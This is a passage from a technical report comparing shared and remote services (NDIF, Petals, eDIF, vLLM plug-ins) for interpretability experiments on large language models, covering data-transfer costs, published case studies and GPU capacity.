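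The evidence is better on how Petals compares with an exclusive allocation. Borzunov and colleagues ran BLOOM on three A100s in one machine with ordinary pipeline parallelism and got 2.46 tokens per second. Three separate Petals servers reached 1.71 on a fast network and 1.23 on a slow one. For a batch of 64 texts, Petals' speed was only 9% lower than the single machine's on the fast network, but 60% lower on the slow one. A group that already has enough GPUs in one place therefore gains no speed by connecting them through Petals.

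### How much data an experiment produces

For large models, the volume of data soon matters more than any of these overheads. Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers, and each hidden state has 16,384 numbers of two bytes. The hidden states of a single token take

126 × 16,384 × 2 bytes ≈ 4.1 MB.

Suppose a researcher has 1,000 prompts of 100 tokens each, or 100,000 tokens. The download then depends almost entirely on what they choose to save:

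| Saved values | Size | At 60 MB/s | At 100 Mbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| One score per prompt | 2 KB | under 1 ms | under 1 ms |
| One layer, last token of each prompt | 33 MB | 0.5 seconds | 2.6 seconds |
| One layer, every token | 3.3 GB | 55 seconds | 4.4 minutes |
| Every layer, last token of each prompt | 4.1 GB | 69 seconds | 5.5 minutes |
| Scores for the whole vocabulary, every token | 26 GB | 7 minutes | 34 minutes |
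| Every layer, every token | 413 GB | 1.9 hours | 9.2 hours |
| Every neuron in every layer, every token | 1.3 TB | 6.2 hours | 30 hours |

These transfer times exclude network latency and the time to run the model, which is short by comparison. A forward pass takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, so 100,000 tokens take 8.1 × 10¹⁶ operations. Sixteen H100s running at a third of their peak speed would finish in about 15 seconds, and the researcher would then spend almost two hours downloading the hidden states.

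Users can easily download the scores described in the vocabulary row without meaning to, because code like the Louvre example saves the model's whole output. Llama 3.1 has about 128,000 possible tokens, so the scores at one position take almost eight times as much space as a hidden state.

The server's GPUs can run out of memory before the connection becomes a problem. The weights leave about 29 GB free on each of the sixteen GPUs. In NDIF's published design, every shard runs the whole experiment, so each GPU probably keeps its own copy of any hidden state the researcher saves. If so, the GPUs can hold hidden states from every layer for about 7,000 tokens, and the researcher would have to split the 413 GB job into at least 15 requests or move the values to the server's ordinary memory as they are produced.

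### Experiments that suit a remote service

Activation patching is close to ideal for remote work because the prompts take a few hundred kilobytes and the result is one number per patch. On NDIF, patching each of the 126 layers in turn for all 1,000 prompts would return about 250 KB of results. On Petals, the same experiment would move 413 GB to the client and another 413 GB back, which would take almost four hours at 60 MB per second without compression.

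Attribution patching can require just as little data transfer, but only if the researcher does the multiplication on the server. The code that Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues give for it saves hidden states and gradients for every token and selects the token of interest after the download. For all layers of the 405B model and the same 1,000 prompts, that download is 826 GB and takes 3.8 hours. Selecting the token inside the trace block would cut this to 8.3 GB and a little over two minutes. Multiplying there too would leave only one number per layer and prompt to download.

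The amount of data a probe experiment transfers depends on where the probe is trained and how many tokens it uses. A linear probe that answers a yes-or-no question about one layer has 16,384 weights, or 33 KB, but its training data can be 3.3 GB if it uses every token. Training the probe on the server, inside a session, avoids downloading that data. The session can keep the data in GPU memory after the first pass, so training doesn't have to run the model again. If the probe needs only the last token of each prompt, the data is just 33 MB. It then makes more sense to download it in half a second and train the probe locally, where training doesn't make other users wait.

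### Bulk collection and sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders are the clearest case of an experiment that doesn't fit. A sparse autoencoder is a network that researchers train to rewrite each hidden state as a sum of a few patterns from a long learned list, in the hope that each pattern stands for something a person can recognise. Learning the list takes a great many hidden states. For 100 million tokens at a single layer of the 405B model, the download is

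10⁸ × 32,768 bytes ≈ 3.3 TB,

or 15 hours at 60 MB per second. A billion tokens would take more than six days, and the researcher would need somewhere to put 33 TB.

Training the autoencoder on the server is difficult because the autoencoder is itself large. With eight times as many patterns as the hidden state has numbers, its two matrices have 2 × 16,384 × 131,072 ≈ 4.3 billion parameters. Training them with Adam at 32-bit precision takes about 16 bytes per parameter, or 69 GB, and each GPU has only 29 GB free. Having sixteen GPUs doesn't help if every shard repeats the whole experiment. Training would also occupy the shared model for far longer than a patch does.

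It would be more workable to put separate training GPUs in the same data centre as the model, so that the hidden states never cross the public internet. The operator would have to offer this, since researchers can't set it up remotely. Heithoff and colleagues' list of obstacles for their users includes the lack of integrated support for remote dictionary learning (the family of methods that includes sparse autoencoders) and activation downloads that sometimes took 30 minutes.

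Their users also asked for compressed outputs and for jobs that chain several steps, such as selecting the strongest activations and then training a probe on them. Selecting reduces the transfer far more than compressing does. Rounding to 8 bits would halve the 413 GB, which still leaves a download of almost an hour, and it would slightly change the numbers under study. Keeping the ten strongest activations of each neuron in a layer, with a note of where each occurred, takes about 3 MB instead of the 10.6 GB for all of that layer's neuron values, but the researcher has to know beforehand what to keep. Anyone who wants to explore the activations freely, or to try one analysis after another on the same data, still needs either a long download or an exclusive allocation next to the disks that store the data.

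## Access to internals through inference engines and other hosted tools

Inference engines such as vLLM and SGLang are built to generate text quickly for many users, and they can also supply activations in bulk. Goodfire, an interpretability company, modified SGLang to collect hidden states for 3 billion tokens from Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters. But engines are fast partly because they merge, discard or never store the values a researcher wants, so someone has to modify the engine or install a plug-in first.

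### Why engines are fast, and what that hides

*Scaling Shapley Energy Attribution to Large LLM Batches* (2026) explains that an engine handles each request in two phases. The engine processes the prompt during prefill, then generates one token per forward pass during decode. Many requests share each pass, as NDIF plans to do with parallel co-tenancy.

Under continuous batching, requests join and leave the batch between passes. In the NNsight code for the Louvre patch, the Louvre prompt was row 1 of a batch. An inference engine instead lays the tokens of all current requests end to end in one long tensor, and the boundaries between requests move from pass to pass. It may also split a long prompt over several passes. A tool that edits "the last token of Louvre" therefore has to find that token's position each time.

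Like a Petals server, the engine stores attention keys and values. Once it has processed "The Colosseum is in the city of", the hidden states for the token "um" are gone and only the keys and values remain. Researchers have to patch that position during prefill, because a later change would mean editing the stored keys and values. *Memory Inception* (2026), which steers models through attention, avoids editing vLLM's store by keeping a second set of keys and values beside it. Engines can also reuse stored keys and values when two prompts start with the same words, so a patch to one user's prompt could carry over into another user's run.

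Fused operations combine several calculations into one GPU program, or kernel, so that intermediate results never reach the GPU's main memory. FlashAttention, the usual attention kernel, multiplies attention scores into the output block by block and discards them, so a hook cannot read them. Even the hidden state can be hard to find. vLLM keeps it as two tensors, and *VERS* (2026) had to edit their sum to steer a model.

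Finally, launching thousands of small kernels from the CPU takes time, so engines record the sequence as a CUDA graph and replay it with a single launch. Replay requires the same operations, tensor shapes and memory addresses every time. According to *CoRun* (2026), an engine with 31 tokens to process may add a dummy token so it can use a graph recorded for 32. A PyTorch hook is Python code on the CPU, so it doesn't run during replay. The researcher can turn the graphs off, which slows generation, or build the intervention into the graph as a GPU operation.

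Inference engines discard the activations needed to compute gradients in a backward pass. None of the engine-based tools below has been shown to return gradients, which attribution patching requires.

A common workaround is to generate text with one program and read the hidden states with another. *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) generated text with vLLM, then ran the prompt and the finished text through the model again with ordinary hooks. Since a token's hidden state doesn't depend on later tokens, one pass recovers the states from every step of generation, apart from small rounding differences. This method can't show how the model would have continued if someone had changed a hidden state during generation.

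### Hooks for models split over several GPUs

Researchers had already built tools for models split across GPUs without using these engines. *FlexModel* (Choi, Asif and colleagues, 2023) wraps PyTorch models so that a researcher's function receives a whole activation even when several GPUs hold pieces of it, much as NDIF does. The function can read or change the activation, and hooks also work during the backward pass, which gives researchers access to gradients. Choi and colleagues used FlexModel on four A100s to look in Llama 2 70B for induction heads, which are attention heads that continue a repeated pattern.

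They measured the overhead on an artificial network with 32 layers and a hook on every one. A step took 0.12 seconds without hooks and 0.40 seconds when the GPUs had to gather each activation. Also copying the activations to ordinary memory raised the time to 6.1 seconds, or 2.6 seconds with memory reserved for fast transfers. Most experiments need fewer hooks, but the test shows that moving data off the GPU can take much longer than gathering it.

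Desai, Huang and Zhu (2026), in *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models*, apply the logit lens and steering to models of up to 70 billion parameters on four 48 GB GPUs. Steering is an intervention that adds a fixed vector to activations during generation to push the output in some direction. They use DeepSpeed, a library that splits the model by tensor parallelism, and save each new token's activations as the model generates it. Only after generation ends do they convert these into word scores. For 1,500 tokens and all 80 layers of Llama 3.1 70B, one type of activation takes

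1,500 × 80 × 8,192 × 2 bytes ≈ 2 GB.

The design is sensible, but the speed claims are weak. The reported 41-fold speed-up is over an older logit-lens program that ran at 0.6 tokens per second on an 8B model because it reran the model for each layer. Desai and colleagues don't report how fast their setup runs without the instrumentation, so the overhead is unknown.

The absolute speeds are also odd. Each GPU holds 35 GB of the 70B model's weights and reads about 768 GB per second, which limits generation of a single text to roughly 22 tokens per second. The reported 20 is close to that limit, but the 8B model reached only 20 to 25, although its limit is nearly nine times higher. One table still contains the instruction "Replace dummy values with measured results", and another lists steering at layers 35 and 62 of Llama 3.1 8B, which has only 32 layers. I would not plan a project around these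 numbers until someone reproduces them.

### Plug-ins that read and edit inside an engine

NNsight users can run models on vLLM without switching libraries. Fiotto-Kaufman's release notes for version 0.5.13, from December 2025, describe rebuilt vLLM support that includes tensor parallelism. The researcher loads the model with the `VLLM` class, sets the number of GPUs, and reads and writes the model's internals in trace blocks as before.

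The best published test of this route is in *vLLM-Lens* (2026), which introduces a competing plug-in from the UK AI Security Institute that reads and steers hidden states between layers. Its developers generated 1,000 answers with OPT-30B and saved one layer's hidden states for every token. vLLM-Lens was about 20% slower than vLLM alone, 8.1 times as fast as the standard Hugging Face library and 10.6 times as fast as NNsight 0.6.3 on vLLM. The developers had tuned their plug-in on the same cluster, and they attribute most of NNsight's delay to problems that a pending update addressed. In a provisional test, the updated NNsight matched vLLM-Lens on one GPU and took 1.9 times as long on four. NNsight has since reached version 0.8.4, so the tenfold gap is probably out of date.

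vLLM-Lens has a stronger case at the largest sizes. It checks vLLM's own records of where each request starts, so it can steer one user's tokens and leave the rest of the batch alone. It also supports pipeline parallelism. On four machines with four H100s each, it ran three lie-detection probes on 371 dialogues with Kimi K2.5, a trillion-parameter model, in under four and a half minutes. But it exposes only the hidden states between layers, so an experiment on single neurons or attention heads would need extra code.

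Other plug-ins try to keep CUDA graphs. *OrigaMI* (Blum, Silberstein and David, 2026) compiles interventions into the graph before the engine starts. A table of on/off switches in GPU memory determines which interventions apply to which request, so the graph never changes. Throughput fell by an average of 1.84% across nine applications, with models of up to 123 billion parameters. Steering one layer of Llama 3.1 8B increased the time between tokens by 1.2% with OrigaMI, 154% with NNsight and 443% with TransformerLens.

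OrigaMI's 1.84% and vLLM-Lens's 20% come from different workloads. OrigaMI's probes typically return a few bytes per request, while the vLLM-Lens test saved a full hidden state for every token.

OrigaMI can also recover attention scores. Its replacement for FlashAttention keeps only scores above a chosen threshold. One token's scores sum to 1, so at a threshold of 0.01 at most 100 can qualify, however long the text is. This added 4.9% to the time between tokens on long prompts, compared with 22.7% for recalculating the scores. Adding a new intervention requires restarting the engine, which slows exploratory work. A restart took 28 seconds for an 8B model. OrigaMI also doesn't strictly separate the memory of different interventions, so it would need more protection before strangers could share it.

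In *vLLM Hook v1*, Ko, Fang and colleagues (2026) describe an IBM plug-in that captures hidden states, queries and keys, and can steer hidden states. Researchers can calculate the attention of selected heads from the saved queries and keys. Version 1 builds these operations into CUDA graphs by default, and Ko and colleagues report a small slowdown in decoding without giving a figure. Yu, Xiong and colleagues (2026) found in *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference* that an earlier version took 10 to 15 times as long as plain vLLM to produce a first token, even at one request per second.

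Yu and colleagues' tool, DMI-Lib, only reads activations. It copies them to a buffer on the GPU and moves them to ordinary memory while the model keeps running, which added 0.4–6.8% to the running time in offline tests on models of up to 14 billion parameters. The connection between GPU and CPU is still a bottleneck, and prefill took roughly seven to eight times as long with all 325 capture points switched on, including attention patterns. They also found that capturing queries or keys at 16-bit precision can slightly change the model's output, because the capture breaks up a fused operation.

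*EasySteer* (Xu, Mei and colleagues, 2025) offers steering and hidden-state capture on vLLM. Steering every layer of a 1.5-billion-parameter model cut batch throughput by 6.5% for long answers and 12.3% for short ones. Blum and colleagues later found that EasySteer matches OrigaMI for simple steering vectors, but that more complex interventions require a slower mode, which reduces throughput by up to 39%.

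Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* shows that bulk collection is much simpler when the text already exists. The team needed only prefill, so it could do without CUDA graphs, which mainly speed up decode. It captured hidden states after the GPUs had combined their results, which avoided gathering. One machine with eight GPUs processed 14,000 tokens per second, so ten machines could finish 3 billion tokens in six hours. The compressed result was 33 TB. Goodfire trained a sparse autoencoder on the data and used it to steer the model, but doesn't explain how the steering works.

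### Feature browsers, fine-tuning services and rented GPUs

Neuronpedia is a website for exploring and steering models without writing code. Much of its content is precomputed. A visitor can look up a feature, one of the patterns a sparse autoencoder has learned, and see which texts activate it and how other people have explained it. The site also has tools for tracing which features lead to an answer and for reading hidden states as words. It was still active in November 2026, when it announced data on 8.6 million neurons from nine models. Its home page lists no prices.

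*Introducing: interp-engine* (Lin, 2026) describes the open-source engine behind these tools, which uses vLLM by default and can read and write at 34 standard points in a model. In Lin's demonstration with DeepSeek V4 Flash, it completed a generation with one of the site's lens tools about seven times as fast as the Hugging Face library. Researchers who need more than the website offers can run interp-engine on their own GPUs.

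Commercial fine-tuning services, such as Tinker from Thinking Machines Lab, train a small adapter on examples the customer sends, running the forward and backward passes on the company's GPUs. The services calculate gradients to update the adapter, but they generally don't return hidden states or gradients with respect to those states. They usually charge by the token. Researchers can use them to produce a model with some unusual behaviour, but then have to study it elsewhere, which they can do only if the service lets them download the adapter.

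On rented GPUs, the researcher can read and change everything, including the weights, and can calculate gradients if there is enough memory. Providers normally charge by the hour, at rates that vary. Hugging Face's *Inference Endpoints (dedicated) documentation* lists a minimum of two 80 GB GPUs for Llama 3 70B and sixteen for Llama 3.1 405B. At an assumed $3 per GPU-hour, these would cost $6 and $48 an hour respectively, whether or not the GPUs are in use.

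### When to use something other than NDIF

GPU time is the main cost of the tools that researchers run themselves. The model column lists the largest model in the published tests or examples.

| Route | Largest model shown | Read | Write | Gradients | Who runs it | Cost to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlexModel | Llama 2 70B | Any module's output | Yes | Yes | Researcher | GPU time |
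| Desai and colleagues | Llama 3.1 70B | Layer, attention and MLP outputs | Steering | None shown | Researcher | GPU time |
| NNsight on vLLM | OPT-30B | Yes | Yes | None shown | Researcher | GPU time |
| vLLM-Lens | Kimi K2.5 (1 trillion) | Hidden states | Steering | None shown | Researcher | GPU time |
| OrigaMI | Mistral Large (123 billion) | Eight locations per layer, plus large attention scores | Yes | None shown | Researcher | GPU time |
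| vLLM Hook v1 | Granite 3.1 8B | Hidden states, queries, keys | Steering | None shown | Researcher | GPU time |
| DMI-Lib | Qwen3-14B | Most activations | No | No | Researcher | GPU time |
| EasySteer | Llama 3.1 8B | Hidden states | Steering | None shown | Researcher | GPU time |
| Goodfire's SGLang version | Kimi K2 Thinking (1 trillion) | Hidden states | Steering | None shown | Goodfire | In-house tool |
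| interp-engine | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 34 points | Yes | None shown | Researcher | GPU time |
| Neuronpedia website | DeepSeek V4 Flash | Features and selected activations | Steering | Not directly | Neuronpedia | No price listed |
| Fine-tuning services | Varies | Outputs and training loss | Adapter only | Used in training, generally not returned | Company | Usually per token |
| Rented GPUs | Whatever fits | Everything | Everything | Yes | Researcher | Hourly rent |

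NDIF is hard to replace for someone without GPUs who wants to patch a large hosted model or needs its gradients. The engine plug-ins are better for a group that has hardware and wants to study long generated answers, since their advantage grows with every token generated. vLLM-Lens is the natural first choice for work that needs only hidden states from a model too new or too large for NDIF to host. OrigaMI's design is better for reading attention scores or continuously monitoring a deployed model, and vLLM Hook is an open-source alternative. DMI-Lib suits large-scale collection from smaller models.

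Before writing an experiment for NDIF, researchers can check whether Neuronpedia already has a relevant feature. Rented GPUs are worth the money when an experiment changes weights throughout a model, uses confidential prompts or would occupy a shared service for hours. FlexModel's backward hooks would work on rented GPUs, but NNsight is the safer starting point for a new project because it also provides gradients on local models and is still under active development.

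## What researchers have studied with shared services

At least two papers from 2025 report running large Llama models on NDIF. One traces how a model keeps track of what the characters in a story believe, and the other examines what the later layers of a deep model contribute. The main publications on eDIF and Petals describe and test the services themselves, though others may well have used the services for research.

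### What NDIF's paper counts include

NDIF's citation page gives a total of 32 papers under the heading "Research Using NDIF". A third-party copy of NDIF's home page claims more than 110 published papers, but that figure combines papers by users of NDIF and users of NNsight. A beta version of NDIF's site advertises more than 1,000 research citations.

Citations are weak evidence of remote use, because NNsight and NDIF share one paper, which NDIF asks users of either to cite. A group that patched GPT-2 on a laptop would cite the same paper as a group that patched Llama 3.1 405B remotely. NDIF's software for finding papers "citing or using NDIF/NNsight" also groups all these cases together.

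The total of 32 might cover only papers with remote runs, since it is so much lower than the others. But the same page includes a request for researchers to report any work that used NNsight or NDIF, so it could equally be a partial list of papers that used either one. NDIF could settle the question from its own records, since every remote job comes with an API key, but anyone else has to read each paper's description of its hardware.

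### How a model tracks characters' beliefs

In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) gave models short stories, such as one in which Bob fills an opaque container with beer, Carla fills another with coffee, and neither can see what the other does. The correct answer is "coffee" when the question is what Carla believes her container holds, and "unknown" when the question is what Bob believes Carla's container holds.

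The researchers worked mainly on Llama 3 70B Instruct, which has 80 layers. One experiment patches the last token of the prompt, a colon, after which the model answers. In the target story, the answer is "coffee", the second drink mentioned, after beer. The source story reverses the order of the characters and containers and uses new drinks. Its answer is "tea", the first drink mentioned.

| Layer of the patch | Answer after the patch | What the hidden state seems to carry |
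|---|---|---|
| 34 to 52 | beer | "the drink mentioned first" |
| after 56 | tea | the drink itself |

"Beer" is the wrong answer to both stories. A patch carrying the word "tea" would have produced "tea", and one carrying nothing relevant would have left "coffee". The hidden state in the middle layers must therefore hold a reference to a position in the story, which the model looks up between layers 52 and 56. Prakash and colleagues call this a lookback. The change to "tea" occurred in all 80 pairs of stories they tested.

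Patching other tokens showed where the reference comes from. In layers 20 to 34, the hidden states for a character and a container each carry a label for whether it came first or second. By layers 33 to 38, the token for a drink also carries the labels of its character and container. The last token receives the labels of the character and container in the question, and attention matches them to the right drink.

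A sentence saying that Bob can observe Carla changes the answer about Bob from "unknown" to "coffee". In layers 10 to 23, patching that sentence alone produces the same change. After layer 31, patching only the later question and answer tokens does. Between those ranges, the answer changes only when both places are patched together. One would expect this if the model matches two copies of a label, since replacing one copy leaves them different.

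Prakash and colleagues ran the 70B model locally on two 80 GB A100s and used NDIF to repeat the patches on Llama 3.1 405B Instruct. They again used 80 pairs of stories per experiment and report finding the same mechanism. If they patched all 126 layers, each experiment took 10,080 patched runs.

The evidence from the 405B model is coarser, though. On the 70B model, the team also trained a filter that picks out the part of the hidden state that matters. They then replaced only that part:

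h_new = W · h_source + (I − W) · h_target

W keeps only the chosen directions of the vector. On the 405B model, the researchers replaced whole hidden states, citing computational constraints. They also ran that model at 8-bit precision, which slightly changes the activations. The same patches had the same effects at both sizes, but the larger model may store the labels differently.

### What the later layers contribute

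In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) asked whether a deeper model uses its extra layers to build longer chains of computation. They ran most of their main experiments on Llama 3.1 70B through NDIF and repeated several on the 8B and 405B models.

Their main intervention skips a layer by passing its input straight to the next one. They then measure how much each later layer's contribution changes. If h_l is the hidden state entering layer l, the layer's contribution is c_l = h_{l+1} − h_l. With c̄_l for the same contribution after the skip, the measure is

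‖c_l − c̄_l‖ / ‖c_l‖

A value of 0 means layer l adds exactly what it added before. The team took the largest value across all tokens of ten maths word problems.

Skipping a layer in the first half of the network changed the later layers a lot, while skipping one in the second half changed them much less. The second half still mattered for the token the model was about to predict, but when the team skipped a layer only at earlier tokens, most layers in the second half had almost no effect on later tokens. Logit lens results are consistent with this, because the top words start to resemble the final answer from about the middle of the network. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the first half gathers and combines information and the second half mostly refines the probabilities of the next token.

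They also tested whether a model uses later layers for harder problems, as it should if it solves them in more consecutive steps. For 20 problems at each difficulty level of a maths benchmark, they averaged the layer numbers, weighting each by the layer's influence. They did the same for questions that need different numbers of facts in sequence. The average didn't rise with difficulty or with the number of facts.

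Samples of ten and twenty examples are small, and taking the largest value lets one unusual token dominate. The null result on difficulty is therefore weaker than the contrast between the two halves, which also appeared in the 8B and 405B models. That contrast is compatible with the belief study, where the 70B model looks up the drink in layers 52 to 56, because the lookup helps predict the next token, and Csordás and colleagues found that later layers matter for that prediction.

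The team ran most of this work on NDIF, so they didn't have to arrange hardware for it. NDIF didn't host the Qwen models or Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, so the team ran those on four 48 GB A6000 GPUs. The 70B experiment took about a day.

### Dictionaries that need less data

Sparse autoencoders need too many hidden states to suit a remote service well. Leask, Nanda and Al Moubayed (2025), in *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)*, cut the number to about a million, roughly 1% of the usual amount. At one layer of Llama 3.1 405B, a million hidden states take up 33 GB and download in nine minutes at 60 MB per second.

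Their method builds its dictionary from real hidden states instead of training one:

1. Take a new hidden state and find the dictionary entry that matches it best.
2. Subtract that entry's share, match the remainder to another entry, and repeat for a fixed number of steps.
3. If the remaining error exceeds a threshold, add the new hidden state to the dictionary.

Leask and colleagues built dictionaries for Llama 3.1 70B and 405B when open-source sparse autoencoders were available only for models with up to 27 billion parameters. Each dictionary entry comes with the prompt and token that produced it, which gives researchers a first clue to its meaning.

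The saving can come with a loss of accuracy. When the dictionary's approximations replaced their activations, the small Pythia models predicted text about as well as they did with a sparse autoencoder's approximations, or slightly worse, while Gemma 2 did substantially worse. It is unclear whether NDIF supplied the hidden states from the large Llama models, but the method would suit the service either way.

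### Would small models have been enough?

These studies offer good evidence that mechanisms carry over between model sizes. Prakash and colleagues found the same effects in Qwen2.5 14B as in the two Llama models. These models span two families and a 29-fold range in size. At the 32-bit precision they used, the 14B model's weights take about 56 GB, so someone with a single A100 could have discovered the mechanism without NDIF. The division between the two halves of the network held over an even wider range, from 8 to 405 billion parameters. Leask and colleagues also cite earlier work that found induction heads in models of different sizes.

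Csordás and colleagues tested more directly whether a larger model performs new kinds of computation, using Qwen 2.5 1.5B and 14B. For every pair of layers, they trained a matrix to predict the larger model's hidden states from the smaller model's. New computation should make some of the larger model's layers hard to predict from any layer of the smaller one. Instead, the best matches were between layers at the same relative depth, such as a quarter of the way up each model. They describe the larger model as a "stretched out" version of the smaller.

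This test took 80 GPU-days on one pair of models small enough to fit together on a single A6000. The average error could also be low despite a small new component that matters for some tasks. The result covers models from 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, well below the sizes that require a shared service.

There is also evidence that results from smaller models don't always carry over to larger ones. Qwen 3 8B and 14B resembled the Llama models when the team skipped layers, but Qwen 3 32B did not. Its early layers seemed to work independently of one another, and information from earlier tokens came together only around layer 40. Size alone can't explain the difference, because the larger Llama 3.1 70B and 405B don't show the same pattern.

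A stronger reason to study large models is that researchers can't find the mechanism behind an ability in a model that lacks the ability. Prakash and colleagues chose their three models because they did well with and without the sentences about who can see whom. When the team extended the stories to three characters, three containers and three drinks, none of the models they tested could consistently handle those sentences. A more capable model might handle the harder stories with the same lookbacks or with a different mechanism, and researchers can't find out which by studying the 14B model.

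Comparisons across model sizes tend to find continuity between small and large models, because they need a task that the smallest model can already do. This excludes the abilities most likely to involve something new. Csordás and colleagues found that, among 132 open models, deeper ones score better even after allowing for the width of their layers. Larger models clearly improve, though not necessarily through a new kind of computation.

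Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues argue that understanding models becomes more important as they grow more capable. That is a good reason to care about large models, but it doesn't show that they work differently inside than small ones. On present evidence, it makes sense to look for a mechanism in the smallest model that can do the task, then check for it in a large one. A shared service suits that check well, since it may take only a few days of a project.

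### Teaching and other fields

NDIF has also tried to reach people who don't write code. In October 2025, it opened a public beta of Workbench, its website for exploring models with interpretability methods, and advertised it as a way to look inside a 405B model without programming (NDIF, 2025). Workbench runs on NNsight and NDIF.

NDIF runs workshops for beginners and develops its training programme with the Public Interest Technology University Network, a consortium of 63 universities and colleges, not all of which necessarily teach with NDIF. Its chat community has more than 1,200 members, which suggests interest but doesn't show how many of them have run a remote experiment.

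The NDIF team at Northeastern University presented the service to neuroscientists in a 2026 conference abstract, *NDIF*. Neuroscientists can't yet record or alter the activity of a whole brain in fine detail, but they can do both in an artificial network. The abstract compares interventions on activations to lesion studies, which examine the effects of brain damage, and to optogenetics, which uses light to control neurons.

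According to the abstract, research with NDIF has already produced insights into how models represent concepts in several languages, reason about other minds and process sentences. The abstract doesn't name the studies, though the one on other minds is presumably the work on beliefs. It invites neuroscientists to collaborate, which isn't evidence that many already do. Prakash and colleagues caution against reading their results as a sign of human-like cognition.

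### Would the work have happened anyway?

The work on models of 70 billion parameters could probably have been done without NDIF, since both teams also ran a Llama model of that size on local GPUs. NDIF may have saved them time or freed those GPUs for other work, but neither paper estimates how much.

The 405B experiments are a more plausible case of research that depended on the service. The weights take 405 GB even at 8-bit precision, while the GPUs that the two teams used for their 70B models hold 160 GB and 192 GB. Csordás and colleagues also used four H200s, with about 564 GB in total, to fine-tune a small model, so they might have been able to run an 8-bit copy of the 405B model without NDIF. Prakash and colleagues might have found an eight-GPU machine on a university cluster, rented one for a few days or left the 405B model out. Leaving it out would have removed the study's check at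 the largest size but not changed its main finding.

These teams are also not typical of the people NDIF most wants to help. Three of the eight people who wrote the belief paper also worked on NDIF, and Csordás and colleagues, at Stanford, had enough hardware for 80 GPU-days of training. A better test would follow researchers without large GPUs, comparing those who got access to NDIF with similar applicants who had to wait. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison.

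## Capacity, and whether the services can grow with the models

The experiments that most clearly needed a shared service ran on Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024. Open-weight models have since reached a trillion parameters. Whether researchers can study those models on NDIF depends mainly on its GPU memory, which in 2026 could hold one very large model at a time.

### NDIF's GPUs in 2026

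According to a third-party copy, from June 2026, of NDIF's *Cracking open AI's black box*, the service uses one machine with eight Nvidia H200 GPUs and six machines with four A40s each. An H200 has 141 GB of memory and an A40 has 48 GB, so the total is

8 × 141 GB + 24 × 48 GB = 1,128 GB + 1,152 GB = 2,280 GB.

The A40s are less useful for large models because each machine has only 192 GB of GPU memory. That is enough for Llama 3.1 70B at 16 bits, but anything much larger would have to run across several machines. The H200 machine can hold all 810 GB of Llama 3.1 405B, which needs two machines with 80 GB H100s.

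These machines belong to Delta, a cluster at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications (NCSA). NCSA's *Delta Hardware and Network* lists eight H200 machines and 100 A40 machines in total, so NDIF has an eighth of the H200s and 6% of the A40s.

Other accounts place NDIF on DeltaAI, a newer cluster at the same centre. NCSA's *DeltaAI Utilized in Groundbreaking Research Project to Democratize AI* announced that plan before DeltaAI had fully opened, and Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues called DeltaAI NDIF's primary infrastructure in 2025. NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* still names DeltaAI, as does NCSA's page about its partners. But NDIF named Delta on its site in April 2026, and DeltaAI has no H200s or A40s. NDIF probably moved after the 2025 paper, leaving the other pages out of date.

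DeltaAI is far larger, with 608 GPUs of 96 GB each, or about 58 TB in total, according to NCSA's *DeltaAI Hardware and Network*. But each machine has only four GPUs, so Llama 3.1 405B would need three machines. *DeltaAI*, a guide from ACCESS, the programme that gives US researchers time on supercomputers, says the cluster uses ARM processors, which can't run software compiled for ordinary servers. It also says the cluster doesn't support Docker, which NDIF's server normally uses. Any of these limits could explain a move to Delta, though NDIF doesn't appear to have given a reason.

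### Models that are loaded, and models that have to wait

NDIF's June 2026 list labels some models "hot" and others "warm". The weight sizes below are based on 16 bits per parameter for the Llama models and 8 bits for DeepSeek R1, the precision at which DeepSeek released it.

| Model | Parameters | Label | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 billion | Hot | 16 GB |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70 billion | Hot | 141 GB |
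| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | Warm | 810 GB |
| DeepSeek R1 | 671 billion | Warm | 671 GB |

NDIF doesn't define the labels on that page. Hot presumably means that the model is already in GPU memory, and warm may mean that its weights are held in the machine's ordinary memory. The sizes fit this reading, since the two warm models together take 1,481 GB, which is too much for the eight H200s but not for the 2,048 GB of ordinary memory. If this reading is right, a researcher who wants R1 while somebody else is using Llama 3.1 405B has to wait or displace Llama.

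The list may not be complete. In April 2026, NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* also advertised gpt-oss-20B, the older GPT-J, and FLUX.1-Schnell, which generates images. NDIF also offered to load models on demand, including checkpoints, the copies that developers save at intervals during training. Checkpoints let researchers study when a mechanism first appears, but each one has to be loaded separately.

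NDIF's server software, *NDIF*, loads a model when it is first requested, according to the package page for version 0.1.3, dated 2 November 2026. Operators can also load or remove a model by hand and set schedules. A full restart removes every loaded model. The page's instructions are for people who run their own server, and the public service may not let every user trigger a load.

This version also partly replaces the protection that NDIF lost when NNsight began sending Python code. In one of the standard installations, the server runs each untrusted request in a new process, separate from the model. NDIF warns that this is "process separation, not a security boundary". The separation also reduces capacity, because activations have to pass between the two processes.

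NDIF doesn't appear to publish loading times, but the timings in Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues' paper allow an estimate. Three of the four libraries they tested loaded the 16 GB of Llama 3.1 8B in 4.5 to 6 seconds, or about 2.7 to 3.5 GB per second, and loading time grew nearly in proportion to model size. At those speeds, R1 would take three to four minutes to load and Llama 3.1 405B four to five. Loading from ordinary memory could be much faster. If each of the eight H200s received 25 GB per second, the 405B model's weights would load in about four seconds, plus software setup time.

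There also seem to be no public figures for NDIF's queue lengths, per-user limits or outages, all of which a researcher with a deadline would want. The closest thing to an operating record comes from a much smaller service that runs the same software.

### The eDIF pilot

eDIF ran its pilot from 12 May to 25 June 2025 as part of a Master's programme at Ansbach University of Applied Sciences. The team had one server with eight RTX A6000s, workstation GPUs with 48 GB each. They advertised by email and on Discord, received 29 applications and admitted 16 researchers from seven European countries. Access was free. Heithoff and colleagues chose applicants partly by whether their experiments would fit on the hardware, so the pilot can't measure demand for models that were too large for it.

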